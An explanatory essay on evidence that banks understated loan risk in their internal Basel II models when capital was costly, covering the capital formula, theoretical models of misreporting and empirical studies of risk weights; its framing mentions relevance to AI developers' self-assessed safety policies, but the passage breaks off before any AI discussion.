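# Evidence that banks understated risk in their internal models when capital was costly, and what it implies for AI developers

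## How banks' own risk estimates set their capital requirements

Since 2007 large banks in many countries have calculated much of the capital they must hold from their own estimates of how risky their loans are. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses first. Loans that look safer require less capital, and banks generally prefer to hold less, so a bank has a reason to rate its loans as safe. But its shareholders lose money if the loans turn out worse than expected. Economists have tried to measure which incentive was stronger, and several studies found that banks' risk estimates were too low, especially at banks short of capital. The answer is also relevant to developers of advanced AI, who assess the dangers of their own models under safety policies they wrote.

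A bank that lends out 100 might fund the loans with 92 of deposits and 8 of capital. Shareholders absorb the first 8 of losses, so if borrowers fail to repay 10, the remaining 2 falls on the depositors or whoever insured them. Banks expect some losses every year and cover them with the interest they charge and with provisions, which are money already set aside. Capital is for the unexpected losses in much worse years. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) uses this distinction throughout. The Committee is the group of bank supervisors that writes the international standards, which countries then turn into their own rules.

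Without a capital requirement, a bank would probably hold less capital than is best for everyone else. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, attribute this to the safety nets around banks. Deposit insurance, central bank support and the expectation of a bailout help prevent needless runs, but they also encourage banks to borrow more and take more risk than is good for society. A minimum capital requirement makes the owners bear part of that cost. Mariathasan and Merrouche (2013), in *The Manipulation of Basel Risk-Weights*, say that capital absorbs losses after they happen and also disciplines shareholders and managers beforehand, because they know they will share in any losses.

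Economists disagree about whether capital is really expensive for banks. Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig have argued that a better-capitalised bank can borrow more cheaply, so extra capital would not hamper it. Mariathasan and Merrouche reply that banks lobby for lower requirements, which would be odd if capital cost them nothing extra. We don't need to settle this dispute to study how banks report risk, because banks act as if capital were costly.

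### From fixed weights to internal models

The Committee's first standard, Basel I, set a minimum capital ratio of 8% in 1988. The ratio is a bank's capital divided by its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of its assets after each is multiplied by a percentage called a risk weight. The weights came from a short list, which Mariathasan and Merrouche summarise as 0% for cash, 20% for claims on banks in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for personal loans, with an optional 10% for some claims on domestic public bodies. Ordinary loans to companies also had a weight of 100%, so a loan of 100 required 8 of capital, whichever company borrowed it.

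Under Basel I, a loan to a financially weak company required no more capital than a loan to a strong one, but it earned more interest. The rules therefore rewarded banks for moving towards riskier borrowers within each category.

Basel II, which the Basel Committee published in 2004 and which took effect in 2007, gave banks two ways to set risk weights. Under the standardised approach, the regulator still fixes the weights, but they now vary with a company's rating if an outside agency has rated it. *The First Pillar*, the part of the Basel II text on minimum requirements, sets them at 20% for ratings from AAA to AA-, 50% for the A grades, 100% from BBB+ down to BB- and 150% below that. Unrated companies stay at 100%. In Germany, where the corporate bond market is small, Behn and colleagues found outside ratings for only 0.1% of the companies in their sample, so the standardised approach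 was nearly the same as Basel I for German business lending.

The alternative was the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, under which a bank's own estimates determine its risk weights. A bank needed its supervisor to approve the underlying models, and in Germany this happened one loan portfolio at a time. Basel III, the revision that followed the 2008 financial crisis, kept internal models but added correctives, including an output floor that limits how far the models can lower a bank's capital requirement.

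### Four inputs and one formula

The IRB approach needs four numbers for a loan to a company.

The probability of default (PD) is the estimated chance that the borrower defaults within one year. A borrower is in default once it is more than 90 days late on a material debt, or once the bank thinks full repayment unlikely. Loss given default (LGD) is the share of the loan that the bank expects to lose if the borrower defaults, after selling any collateral and pursuing the debt. Exposure at default (EAD) is the amount the borrower would owe when it defaults, including any more money it draws from a credit line before then. Maturity (M) is the remaining life of the loan in years, averaged over the scheduled payments, with a general minimum of one year and a maximum of five.

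In the foundation version of the approach the bank estimates only the PD. The Committee supplied the rest: an LGD of 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan to a company, a maturity of 2.5 years, and an EAD that includes 75% of most undrawn commitments. A company that has drawn 60 of a credit line of 100 thus has an EAD of 90. In the advanced version the bank estimates PD, LGD and EAD itself and works out the maturity of each loan. Both versions use the same formula, and the bank has no say in it. For a loan to a large company the capital requirement K, as a share of the exposure, is

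K = LGD × [ N( G(PD) / √(1 − R) + √(R / (1 − R)) × G(0.999) ) − PD ] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

with

R = 0.12 × w + 0.24 × (1 − w), where w = (1 − e^(−50 × PD)) / (1 − e^(−50))

b = (0.11852 − 0.05478 × ln PD)²

Risk-weighted assets = 12.5 × K × EAD

N is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, and G is its inverse. The expression inside N comes from a model by the economist Robert Merton in which a company defaults when its assets are worth less than it owes. G(PD) converts the bank's PD into how far the company's assets must fall before it defaults. G(0.999) represents an economy so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. R is the correlation, which determines how closely the company's fortunes follow the economy's. It is near 0.24 for the safest companies and falls towards 0.12 for the riskiest, on the reasoning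 that riskier companies tend to fail for reasons unrelated to the economy. Applying N to the whole expression gives the share of borrowers with that PD that would default in such a year.

Subtracting the PD removes the expected loss, which provisions should already cover. The final fraction adjusts for maturity, because a borrower with four years left on a loan has more time to deteriorate than one with one year left. The adjustment is proportionally larger for safe borrowers, whose credit quality has more room to decline. The factor of 12.5, which is 1 divided by 8%, converts capital into risk-weighted assets. Overall, capital is LGD times the gap between the default rate in a terrible year and the default rate in an average one, scaled up for longer loans.

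For a loan of 100 with the standard foundation inputs and a PD of 0.1%, the correlation is 0.234 and the terrible-year default rate is 3.42%. Subtracting the PD and multiplying by the LGD of 45% gives 1.49%, which the maturity factor of 1.59 raises to 2.37%. The bank therefore needs 2.37 of capital, equivalent to a risk weight of 29.65%. With a PD of 1%, the correlation is 0.193 and the terrible-year default rate is 14.03%. The same steps give 5.86% before the maturity factor of 1.26 and 7.39% after it, for a risk weight of 92.32%. Both risk weights match the Basel Committee's *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights* (2019), a table annexed to the Basel II text. The Committee also planned to scale up all IRB credit requirements, and its best estimate of the factor was 1.06, which would raise the weights to 31.4% and 97.9%.

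Basel I required 8 of capital for either loan. With that 8, the same bank can now lend about 337 at a PD of 0.1%. For loans to companies, IRB requires more capital than the flat 100% weight only when the PD is above roughly 1.3%.

The risk weights in the table below come from the Committee's annex. The last column shows how much the weight rises from the row above, on average, for each basis point (hundredth of a percentage point) increase in the PD.

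| PD | Risk weight | Capital for a loan of 100 | Rise in risk weight per basis point of PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 14.44% | 1.16 | – |
| 0.05% | 19.65% | 1.57 | 2.6 points |
| 0.10% | 29.65% | 2.37 | 2.0 points |
| 0.25% | 49.47% | 3.96 | 1.3 points |
| 0.50% | 69.61% | 5.57 | 0.8 points |
| 1.00% | 92.32% | 7.39 | 0.5 points |
| 2.00% | 114.86% | 9.19 | 0.2 points |
| 5.00% | 149.86% | 11.99 | 0.1 points |

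The curve is steepest at the bottom because safe companies default mostly in severe downturns, so their default rate rises by a larger multiple in the terrible year. It rises about 34-fold for a PD of 0.1%, against 14-fold for a PD of 1%. The Committee also set a floor of 0.03% on the PD that banks may enter into the formula for any company.

Lowering a PD estimate by a small fixed amount therefore saves more capital on a safe borrower than on a risky one. Cutting 5 basis points from a PD of 0.10% saves 0.80 of capital per 100 lent, while the same cut from a PD of 1.00% saves about 0.14. Halving the PD saves more at 1.00% (1.82) than at 0.10% (0.80), although the saving at 0.10% is still the larger share of the requirement (34% against 25%).

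Researchers have drawn different predictions from the same curve. Behn and colleagues expected understatement to be worst among safe borrowers, where a small reduction in PD brings a large reduction in capital. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, expected larger distortions among risky borrowers, because a bank must lower the PD further there to get the same capital relief. Each prediction follows from the formula under a different assumption about how banks cut PDs, so where the understatement falls on the curve is, by itself, fairly weak evidence about motive.

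The capital requirement is proportional to LGD, but not to PD. A bank on the advanced version that reports an LGD of 30% when the correct figure is 45% therefore cuts its requirement by a third, at any PD.

### Why regulators relied on the banks

The Basel Committee's *The Internal Ratings-Based Approach* (2001), a consultation paper published during the drafting of Basel II, gives two official reasons for basing capital requirements on banks' internal ratings. The first was risk sensitivity, because requirements based on these ratings could follow the causes of loss more closely than requirements based on a few categories. The second was "incentive compatibility". Economists usually use this term to mean that a person does best by telling the truth, but the Committee used it in the narrower sense that the rules would encourage banks to keep improving their risk management. That doesn't ensure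 truthful reporting, since a bank with excellent risk management can still gain by reporting a lower risk estimate.

Both reasons rest on the fact that banks know their borrowers. A lender sees a company's accounts and payment record and often forms a view of its managers, and a supervisor could hardly repeat that work for every loan. Plosser and Santos note that the IRB approach was praised for using this private information. They add that those who praised it assumed banks would keep using the information fully once it affected how much capital they had to hold.

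The Basel Committee's "use test", described in its newsletter *The IRB Use Test* (2006), was meant to keep banks' estimates honest. A bank's ratings and loss estimates must play an essential role in approving credit, managing risk, allocating capital internally and governing the bank. The bank may not build a rating system only to satisfy the capital rules. If it has one set of numbers, a PD that is too low will also lead it to lend to the wrong companies. But the Committee lets a bank use different estimates for different purposes, such as PDs over the whole life of a loan when it sets prices, provided that it documents the differences and shows the supervisor that they are reasonable. This leaves room for two sets of numbers, and the supervisor has to judge whether they differ for legitimate reasons or to reduce the bank's capital requirement.

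Loss exposure is the extent to which those who assess a risk lose money if it materialises. Shareholders absorb the first losses on bad loans, so a bank that deceives itself about its borrowers should hurt its own owners. Mariathasan and Merrouche's point about discipline is a reason to require capital, and it extends to the estimates. I think this is the strongest part of the case, but it is partly circular. Shareholders' stake depends on how much capital the bank holds, and under the IRB approach the required amount depends on the bank's own estimates, so an understated PD also permits a smaller stake.

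The Committee acknowledged in its 2005 explanatory note that banks "have an incentive to minimise the capital they hold", and the Basel II text contains many safeguards. Someone who does not stand to benefit from the loan must assign or approve the rating. A unit independent of the lending staff must run the rating system, and internal auditors must review it every year. Banks must base PD estimates on at least five years of data from at least one source. During the first years, temporary floors kept capital requirements from falling below 95%, then 90%, then 80% of their level under the 1988 rules.

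Many of these safeguards protect against honest error, or against a loan officer who wants a deal to go through. For instance, Basel II required banks to add a margin of conservatism to their estimates, and the margin was to grow with the likely range of "unpredictable errors". The Committee also chose the severe one-in-a-thousand standard partly to protect against mistakes in banks' estimates. Both measures work better against mistakes that fall on either side of the truth than against mistakes that lean one way because the whole bank, including the independent rating unit, benefits from a lower requirement. Basel II also required that models have no known material biases, and it put the burden of proof on the bank. But supervisors had to detect a bias before they could enforce this, and Plosser and Santos note that the rules specified no penalty for a model that performed badly.

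### Three yardsticks for understatement

Here, a bank understates risk when it reports less risk than outcomes, other banks' estimates or its own information support, whether or not anyone intended it. These three comparisons can give different results.

The most direct way to check a reported PD is to compare it with later defaults. If 3% of borrowers with a reported PD of 1% default year after year, the PD was too low. A single year is much weaker evidence, because Basel II defines the PD for companies as a long-run average, and defaults in a recession will exceed even an accurate average. Chance also makes errors hard to detect, especially for safe borrowers. Suppose a bank has 1,000 borrowers with a true PD of 0.1%. If defaults are independent, the bank will average one default a year, but it will see none in about 37% of years and three or more in about 8%. The capital formula assumes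 that defaults are correlated, which would make the yearly count vary more. Understated PDs therefore take longest to detect among safe borrowers, where a small cut in PD also reduces required capital the most. Researchers can partly remove the effect of the business cycle by comparing groups of loans over the same years, as Behn and colleagues did with loans under the two approaches.

Comparing different banks' estimates for the same borrower avoids the wait. A PD describes the borrower, not the loan, so two banks that lend to the same company are estimating the same quantity. Behn and colleagues point out that loan contracts commonly contain cross-default clauses, under which a default on one loan puts the company in default on all of them. LGD is less comparable, since one bank may be better than another at recovering money. Plosser and Santos compared each bank's PD with the median among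 the reporting banks in the same syndicate, a group of banks that share one loan. They note that this measures bias relative to other banks, not accuracy in predicting defaults. If every bank in the syndicate understates its PD by the same amount, the comparison won't reveal it, and a bank with an unusually low PD may be the one that estimated the borrower's risk correctly.

The interest rate a bank charges gives a closer indication of how risky it believed a loan was. On a loan with an LGD of 45%, a PD of 0.1% implies an expected loss of 0.045% of the loan per year, and a PD of 1% implies 0.45%. If a bank reports the lower PD but charges the rate it normally charges companies with the higher one, either it is earning an unusually good margin or it priced in a risk it didn't report. Plosser and Santos test whether some banks charge more per unit of reported risk, and whether some banks' reported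 PDs explain less of the variation in the rates they charge. A weak link between reported PDs and rates would suggest that the people setting the rates had information that the reported PDs did not reflect.

Prices are noisy evidence, though. An interest rate also reflects collateral, maturity, the bank's funding costs, competition for the customer and the other business the bank hopes to win from it, and the Committee expressly allowed pricing models to use different PDs. A high rate on one loan is therefore weak evidence that the bank understated its risk. A consistent gap between prices and reported PDs, among similar loans and at the banks with the most to gain from low PDs, is much harder to explain as an honest mistake. Such a gap suggests that the bank had reason to know its PDs were too low, whereas defaults and other banks' estimates can show only that they were too low.

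## Why a bank that bears its losses might still report too little risk

A bank may understand a company perfectly well and still report too low a PD for it. The bank uses its own view of the loan to decide whether to lend and at what price, and mistakes there cost its shareholders money. The reported PD determines how much capital the bank must hold, but changing it has no effect on whether the company will repay.

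*Regulating a Model* (Leitner and Yilmaz, 2016) describes the concern that banks will use their best models for trading and show their regulators models that underestimate risk. In *Rational blinders* (Colliard, 2013), the bank likewise calculates its expected profit from the true risk of its loans, even if it has reported a more favourable model to the regulator. A bank that bears its losses therefore has a reason to find out how risky its loans are, but much less reason to tell the regulator.

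### When a low estimate pays

Leaving limited liability aside for now, a bank gains by understating a risk when

capital saved × cost of capital > chance of detection × penalty

The expected loss on the loans doesn't appear, because it is the same whichever PD the bank reports.

Suppose two banks each have €10 billion of loans to large companies with a true PD of 1%. On the risk-weight curve, each needs €739 million of capital if it reports the truth and €557 million if it reports 0.5%. With an LGD of 45%, each expects to lose €45 million a year on the loans in either case. The supervisor has a 10% chance each year of detecting the low PD and would then impose a penalty of €100 million. The strong bank has plenty of spare capital, so another euro of it costs only 2 cents a year. The weak bank is close to its minimum ratio and would have to sell new shares at a poor price to keep lending,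 so another euro costs it 15 cents. (Only the capital requirements come from the real rules. The other amounts are illustrative.)

| | Strong bank | Weak bank |
|---|---|---|
| Capital saved | €182 million | €182 million |
| Cost of capital per year | 2% | 15% |
| Yearly gain from the low PD | €3.6 million | €27.3 million |
| Expected yearly penalty | €10 million | €10 million |
| More profitable report | 1% (true) | 0.5% (false) |

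The two banks have the same loans and the same information about them, but only the weak one gains by understating the risk. A bank starts to gain from understating when its cost of capital reaches about 5.5%.

Sizova (2021), in *Banks’ Next Top Model*, derives a version of this trade-off. A bank makes an investment of size 1, which fails with a probability ω that only the bank knows. The bank reports a probability ω′, must hold capital K(ω′), and pays a penalty T(ω′) if the investment fails. If the bank is indifferent to risk, its payoff is

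1 − K(ω′) − ω × T(ω′)

and a false report beats the truth when

K(ω) − K(ω′) > ω × [T(ω′) − T(ω)]

The left-hand side is the capital saved, with the cost of capital set to 1. The right-hand side is the extra penalty times the chance of paying it. That chance is the true ω, because misreporting an investment doesn't change its prospects. The bank uses its accurate belief only here, to work out how far it can understate risk before the expected penalty outweighs the saving. With no penalties, every bank would report the lowest risk possible.

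Colliard (2015), in *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation*, also assumes that reporting a wrong model hurts the bank even if nobody catches it. The bank has to spend time persuading a supervisor to rely on the model, and the model may lead the bank into some bad decisions. This harm grows with the distance between the reported model and the true one, so many banks in Colliard's simulations understate their risk somewhat instead of reporting the minimum. The Basel Committee's use test should increase the harm.

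But a bank may be able to understate its risk without falsifying anything. Colliard cites a comparison by the economist Nikola Tarashev of academic credit-risk models, applied to BBB-rated bonds. The most pessimistic model implied regulatory capital of 2.8% and the most optimistic 2.3%, or 18% less. A bank that picks the optimistic one is using a respectable model, so its supervisor is less likely to detect the understatement and would struggle to justify a penalty. Intent would also be very hard to prove, perhaps even to colleagues inside the bank.

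### Losses that fall on someone else

In the example above, the two banks bear all their losses. Under limited liability, however, shareholders can lose only what they have put into the bank. Suppose a bank lends 100 and faces a 2% chance of a crisis in which it loses 12. If it holds 7.39 of capital, its shareholders lose 7.39 in the crisis and the deposit insurer pays the other 4.61. If a low PD lets it hold only 5.57, the shareholders lose 5.57 and the insurer pays 6.43. The expected loss on the loans is 0.24 either way, but the shareholders' part of it falls from 0.148 to 0.111.

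Each unit of capital that a bank avoids holding spares its shareholders one unit of loss if the bank fails. The expected saving is 0.01 units a year for a bank with a 1% annual chance of failing and 0.10 units for a bank with a 10% chance. So the banks most likely to fail gain the most from a lower requirement, even before counting the difficulty of selling new shares. Colliard reaches the same result more generally.

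Depositors who stood to lose money would demand higher interest from a bank with little capital, so the shareholders would pay for the risk they were shifting. Insured depositors have no reason to do this. The insurer could charge risky banks more, but Colliard notes that relatively few countries do, and that their premiums depend on risk-weighted assets, so a bank in those countries that understates its risk also gets cheaper insurance. Expected bailouts have a similar effect on other lenders, because a bondholder who expects a government rescue will accept a low interest rate from a weak bank. In Colliard's analysis, the problem remains even when uninsured lenders can spot an optimistic model, because they and the shareholders still gain jointly by leaving losses to the insurer.

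Limited liability can also weaken a bank's incentive to form accurate beliefs about its losses. With 5.57 of capital, shareholders lose everything whether the loans lose 8 or 20. Colliard points out that errors in forecasting losses beyond the point of failure therefore don't matter to the bank, although capital requirements exist because of those losses. The IRB approach partly avoids this problem because the bank takes its estimate of extreme losses from the Committee's formula. When a bank models extreme losses itself, its exposure to losses is a weaker reason to trust the result.

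### Whether a leverage limit helps

Blum (2008), in *Why 'Basel II' may need a leverage ratio restriction*, combines limited liability with weak supervision. Banks report their own risk, and supervisors have limited ability to identify or punish dishonest banks. Blum's remedy is a leverage limit, which requires a minimum amount of capital relative to total assets, whatever their risk. Shareholders with more money in the bank gain less from the option to walk away from its debts. The bank also has more net worth that a supervisor can take if it is caught. Mariathasan and Merrouche use the same reasoning to predict that thinly capitalised banks will understate risk most, because they gain more from doing so and have less to lose if caught.

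In the example, the weak bank's expected penalty was €10 million a year. But an understated PD is most likely to be discovered when loans default, and by then the weak bank may be unable to pay. If it can't pay in half of the cases, the expected penalty falls to €5 million, and understating risk is profitable at any cost of capital above about 2.7%.

A leverage limit can also remove the saving. Suppose a bank holds only loans with a true PD of 0.1%, which require 2.37 of capital per 100 of loans. Reporting a PD of 0.03% would normally reduce that to 1.16. If a leverage limit requires 3 per 100 whatever PD the bank reports, reporting the lower figure saves it no capital.

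Colliard nevertheless argues that leverage limits can make misreporting worse. In a version of the model with a single bank, the limit does reduce understatement, but it also makes a safe bank hold more capital than its loans warrant. With many banks lending to the same pool of borrowers, the limit can increase understatement. Safe banks that run into the limit lend less, so interest rates rise. Riskier banks, which already have to hold more capital than the limit requires, now earn more on each extra loan and choose more optimistic models in order to lend more. Colliard would instead make required capital depend less on reported risk across the whole range of reports.

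Colliard traces the disagreement to Blum's simpler model, which has two types of bank and two levels of loss. But Colliard's own result depends on safe banks cutting their lending instead of raising capital, and the main model assumes each bank's capital is fixed. Colliard illustrates the interest-rate effect with simulations and does not estimate its size in real loan markets. Blum's point that a bank needs something to lose holds whether or not Colliard's result does.

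### Audits, and penalties that come too late

A supervisor that can't audit every bank must choose which ones to audit. *Auditing and Bank Capital Regulation* (Prescott, 2004) concludes that audits should concentrate on the banks that report the least risk, because they hold the least capital. A risky bank can lower its capital requirement by claiming to be safe, but no bank gains by exaggerating its risk.

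The weak bank in the example shows how much auditing this might take. Assume that an audit always uncovers the true PD and leads to the €100 million penalty. To deter the bank from reporting 0.5%, the supervisor must audit such reports with a probability above 27%. Reporting 0.1% would save €502 million of capital, so deterring that requires a probability above 75%. A larger penalty would allow fewer audits, as long as the bank could pay it.

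In the published version of Colliard's work, *Strategic Selection of Risk Models and Bank Capital Regulation* (2019), auditing is the main defence against biased models. To save on audits, the supervisor makes capital requirements less sensitive to reported risk than would be ideal. A national supervisor may also tolerate biased models because it prefers different capital ratios from those the international authorities have set. The chance of detection therefore depends on the supervisor's willingness to find bias as well as its skill.

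A regulator can wait for losses instead of auditing beforehand, and fine banks whose losses were unlikely under the models they reported. Colliard shows that such fines can make truthful reporting the best choice even if misreporting has no other cost. A safe bank will accept the risk of a heavy fine for high losses because it expects to pay rarely, while a risky bank does better to admit its risk and avoid the fine. This works if competing models make clearly different predictions about losses that the bank can survive. Regulators already use a penalty of this type for trading models.

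*The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital* (Prescott, 1997) examined a proposal to let banks choose how much capital to hold and fine them if their losses exceeded it. The paper found that the proposed fines were inefficient and might have to be very high.

Evidence on loans also accumulates slowly. IRB capital is supposed to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. Colliard calculates that if supervisors looked only for years in which losses exceeded that capital, a bank that reported a tenth of its true risk would go unnoticed for a hundred years on average. By contrast, if trading losses should exceed a bank's daily forecast on one day in 100, blatant optimism in the forecast can show up after about 100 days. Supervisors can also compare PDs with ordinary defaults, which takes much less than a century but, as the arithmetic for safe borrowers showed,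 can still take years.

The evidence that a model is too optimistic may also arrive after the bank has failed. Suppose two models agree about losses up to 6% of the loans and differ only about larger ones. A bank that reports the optimistic model holds capital equal to 4% of its loans. Only a loss above 6% could discredit the model, but a loss that large would already have bankrupted the bank, making a fine worthless. Colliard gives the example of Dexia, which had good risk-weighted capital ratios before the losses that led to its nationalisation.

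Colliard considers three solutions to this problem. Regulators could require enough capital for every bank to survive until the evidence appears, but this would restrict lending by safe banks. They could pay banks for reporting high risk, which might be very expensive. Or the government could rescue failing banks that had reported high risk and leave the shareholders of other failing banks with nothing. Rescuing only the banks that gave warning would strengthen the incentive to report honestly, whereas a bailout that every bank expects weakens it. But banks may doubt that the government would let the other banks' shareholders lose everything in the middle of a crisis.

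### When a bank would rather not know

So far the bank already knows the true risk. Leitner and Yilmaz let it decide how much to find out. In their numerical example, a bank owes 1 and has 1 in cash plus some other assets. It can invest the cash in a project that pays either 2 or nothing. There are four equally likely situations:

| Situation | Chance of success | Bank's other assets | Project's value to shareholders and creditors together | Project's value to shareholders |
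|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.3 | −0.80 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.3 | −0.20 | +0.22 |
| 3 | 40% | 0.8 | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |

In situation 2 the project loses 0.20 on average. It fails 60% of the time, and creditors then recover only 0.3 of the 1 they are owed, so their expected loss is 0.42. Because creditors bear that loss, shareholders gain 0.22 on average. A regulator who knew which situation applied would allow the project only in situation 4.

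The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the situation exactly, or a crude one that shows only whether it is situation 1. If the regulator sees every model, a bank that builds the detailed one may invest only in situation 4, which is worth 0.15 on average to shareholders. If the bank has only the crude model, the regulator allows the project in situations 2, 3 and 4, because its average value across those three is positive. This is worth 0.185 to shareholders, so the bank chooses not to build the detailed model. It then invests in situation 3 as well, where both shareholders and creditors lose.

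If the regulator commits not to look, the bank builds both models, shows only the crude one, and uses the detailed one to avoid situation 3. The average gain to shareholders and creditors together rises from 0.05 to 0.10, so the regulator does better by letting the bank keep a second set of models.

If the bank owes only 0.8, full monitoring becomes the better policy, because shareholders bear more of the losses and want the detailed model even though the regulator will see it. In the general model, banks with more debt also produce less information at any given level of monitoring above zero. More capital can therefore improve what a bank knows as well as what it reports.

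Leitner and Yilmaz point to a similar result by Polinsky and Shavell on product safety, that requiring firms to disclose risks can lead them to investigate those risks less. This danger is probably modest for ordinary business loans, because a bank can hardly price them without assessing its borrowers. It seems more serious for rare losses, which a bank can ignore for years without hurting its everyday business.

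### What holds banks back

Shareholders have more to lose than the bank's capital. A banking licence gives them a claim on future profits, which they forfeit if the bank fails or the supervisor withdraws the licence. Suppose the weak bank's licence is worth €4 billion and detection brings a 5% chance of losing it. That adds €200 million to the penalty of €100 million, so the expected yearly penalty rises to €30 million and the bank does better by reporting its risk accurately. But a weak bank may not survive to earn those future profits, which lowers the value of its licence. If the licence is worth only €2 billion, the expected penalty is €20 million and the bank again gains by understating its risk.

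Concern for reputation may also restrain excessive risk-taking, though less so where competition is strong, according to earlier work by Boot and Greenbaum that Feess and Hege (2004) cite in *The Basel II Accord*. Colliard describes numerical work by Cuoco and Liu on trading models, in which the threat of higher capital requirements in future had a powerful disciplining effect. Managers also have reason to be cautious because they can't spread their careers across many banks, and Sizova finds that more cautious banks need smaller penalties to report honestly.

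These restraints change how much a bank understates its risk, but Colliard argues that the incentive to understate remains unless they are so strong that every bank would hold the required capital voluntarily. The restraints are also likely to be weakest at banks close to failure, where the saving from holding less capital is worth most.

### What the models predict

According to Colliard, a bank has more reason to report an optimistic risk estimate when its capital ratio is low, demand for loans is high, its loans are relatively safe, misreporting costs it little, capital requirements respond strongly to reported risk, or regulators have raised a floor that doesn't bind it. Colliard adds that honest mistakes should not vary with market conditions or rule changes.

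That last claim is a little too strong, because some of the same conditions also make honest mistakes more likely. The table groups the predictions most relevant to the empirical studies and gives an innocent explanation for each.

| Understatement should be greater where | Reason in the inequality | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Capital is scarce | Each unit saved is worth more, and the bank can pay less in penalties | Weak banks may also have poorer risk management |
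| A lower estimate saves a lot of capital | The gain from each understatement is larger | Safe borrowers rarely default, so their PDs are hard to estimate |
| Banks have wide discretion | An optimistic choice is easier to defend | Experts can disagree more where the method is open |
| Detection is slow | The expected penalty is smaller | Honest errors also last longer when evidence is sparse |

A study can rule out more innocent explanations if it compares the same bank, or the same borrower, under different incentives. If a bank's risk estimates fall only where lower estimates reduce its capital requirement, poor data and weak staff are much less plausible explanations.

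## Changes in average risk weights after banks switched to internal models

If banks began to understate risk once they could use their own models, their average risk weights should have fallen at about that time. The average risk weight is a bank's risk-weighted assets divided by its total assets, and large banks publish both figures. Mariathasan and Merrouche collected them for 115 banks in 21 OECD countries from 2004 to 2010. Supervisors approved all of these banks for the IRB approach between 2007 and 2010, so Mariathasan and Merrouche could compare each bank with itself before approval and with banks still waiting for approval. They also controlled for the bank's size, its total lending and economic growth in its home country.

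After approval to use internal models, the average risk weight at the average bank fell by 2.9 percentage points, from 51.5% to 48.6%. This raised the bank's capital ratio by 0.64 percentage points, from 10.57% to 11.21%, without any new capital. Mariathasan and Merrouche note that much of the later debate over Basel III concerned a change of about two percentage points.

A fall isn't evidence of understatement by itself, because lower capital requirements were one of the Basel Committee's stated goals for the IRB approach. Mariathasan and Merrouche consider four explanations: better measurement, safer portfolios, faulty models and manipulation. Suppose a bank has 100 of loans to large companies, all with the flat Basel I weight of 100%. Half of the money is with borrowers whose true PD is 0.25% and half with borrowers whose true PD is 2%. The IRB risk weights then give these results:

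| Explanation | What the bank does after approval | Average risk weight |
|---|---|---|
| Better measurement | Reports both PDs correctly | 82% |
| Safer portfolio | Moves to 61 of safe loans and 39 of risky ones, and reports both PDs correctly | 75% |
| Faulty model | Honestly estimates the risky borrowers' PD at 1.3% | 75% |
| Manipulation | Knows the PD is 2% but reports 1.3% | 75% |

An outsider who sees only the 75% can't tell whether the bank lent to different borrowers, made a mistake or misreported. The researchers therefore had to look for other evidence that would distinguish these explanations.

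### Testing the four explanations

If banks had only moved into safer assets, the effect of approval should disappear after controlling for the mix of assets. Mariathasan and Merrouche replaced total lending with separate figures for corporate loans, residential loans and liquid assets. Few banks reported this breakdown, which left 148 yearly observations, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. The effect was significant again when they stopped adjusting for the calendar year, but without that adjustment any general decline in risk weights over the period counts as an effect of approval. A shift to safer assets therefore remains a possible explanation for the average bank. *Are risk-based capital requirements detrimental to corporate lending?* gives this explanation some support. Among European banks from 2008 to 2014, those that made more use of the IRB approach cut their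 corporate lending more, or expanded it less. Corporate loans usually have high risk weights, so this would lower the average risk weight without any misreporting.

The result for weakly capitalised banks held up better. Their average risk weights fell significantly more than those of well-capitalised banks, even with the breakdown of assets included, as Blum's model predicts. But the main tests defined "weak" very broadly, as having a ratio of Tier 1 capital (the higher-quality part, mostly shareholders' equity) to total assets below the sample mean plus one standard deviation. In a bell-shaped distribution, about five banks in six would qualify, so the tests in effect compared a few very well-capitalised banks with all the others. Mariathasan and Merrouche found the same pattern with the dividing line at the mean, although that test used the larger sample without the asset breakdown.

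If average risk weights fell because banks measured risk better, then Basel I had required too much capital and banks could safely hold less. Capital relative to total assets did fall at weakly capitalised banks after approval, though it rose at well-capitalised ones. To test whether the reduction was safe, Mariathasan and Merrouche looked at banks that went bankrupt, needed public capital or had to merge between 2007 and 2010. Before these failures, average risk weights rose at banks that had not yet switched to internal models, as one would expect of banks in trouble, but not at banks that had switched. They even fell at the weakly capitalised banks that had switched, though Mariathasan and Merrouche note in a summary for the website VoxEU that this fall was not statistically significant. The lack of a rise is the more useful finding, because it suggests that internal models gave less warning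 of failure than the old fixed weights, although it doesn't show whether the banks knew this.

If a bank's model underestimated risk by mistake, loan officers who relied on it should also make more bad loans. Impaired loans, on which a bank no longer expects full repayment, did increase after approval at well-capitalised banks, but not at the weakly capitalised banks, where reported risk had fallen most. This is consistent with weak banks judging borrowers accurately when they lent but reporting lower risk to their supervisors. Mariathasan and Merrouche also offer an alternative explanation, that weak banks may be slower to admit that a loan is impaired. In that case the figures provide little evidence about the quality of these banks' models, although they would suggest that the banks hid impaired loans as well as understating risk.

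Average risk weights also fell less where external audit was stronger, and fell more in countries where the supervisor had many IRB banks to oversee. The measure of audit strength was based on seven questions, such as whether auditors must report a bank's misconduct to the supervisor and whether the supervisor can take legal action against auditors. Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that honest mistakes would not vary with supervision in this way, because a supervisor is unlikely to know more about a bank's risks than the bank does. I find this only partly convincing, because a supervisor who has reviewed ten banks' models may notice that the eleventh is unusual, whether the cause is a mistake or a deliberate choice.

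Weakly capitalised banks also increased their dividends relative to their assets after approval, and slowed their lending by less than well-capitalised banks did. Mariathasan and Merrouche take this as a sign that weak banks were less prudent in general. This test is probably the least informative, since a bank that really does need less capital also has more to pay out.

Mariathasan and Merrouche argue that only manipulation can account for all of the results, though they don't claim to have eliminated any of the four explanations. Their argument seems right, but a mixture of safer portfolios, slow recognition of bad loans and some honest optimism could account for much of the evidence.

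### Who switched, and when

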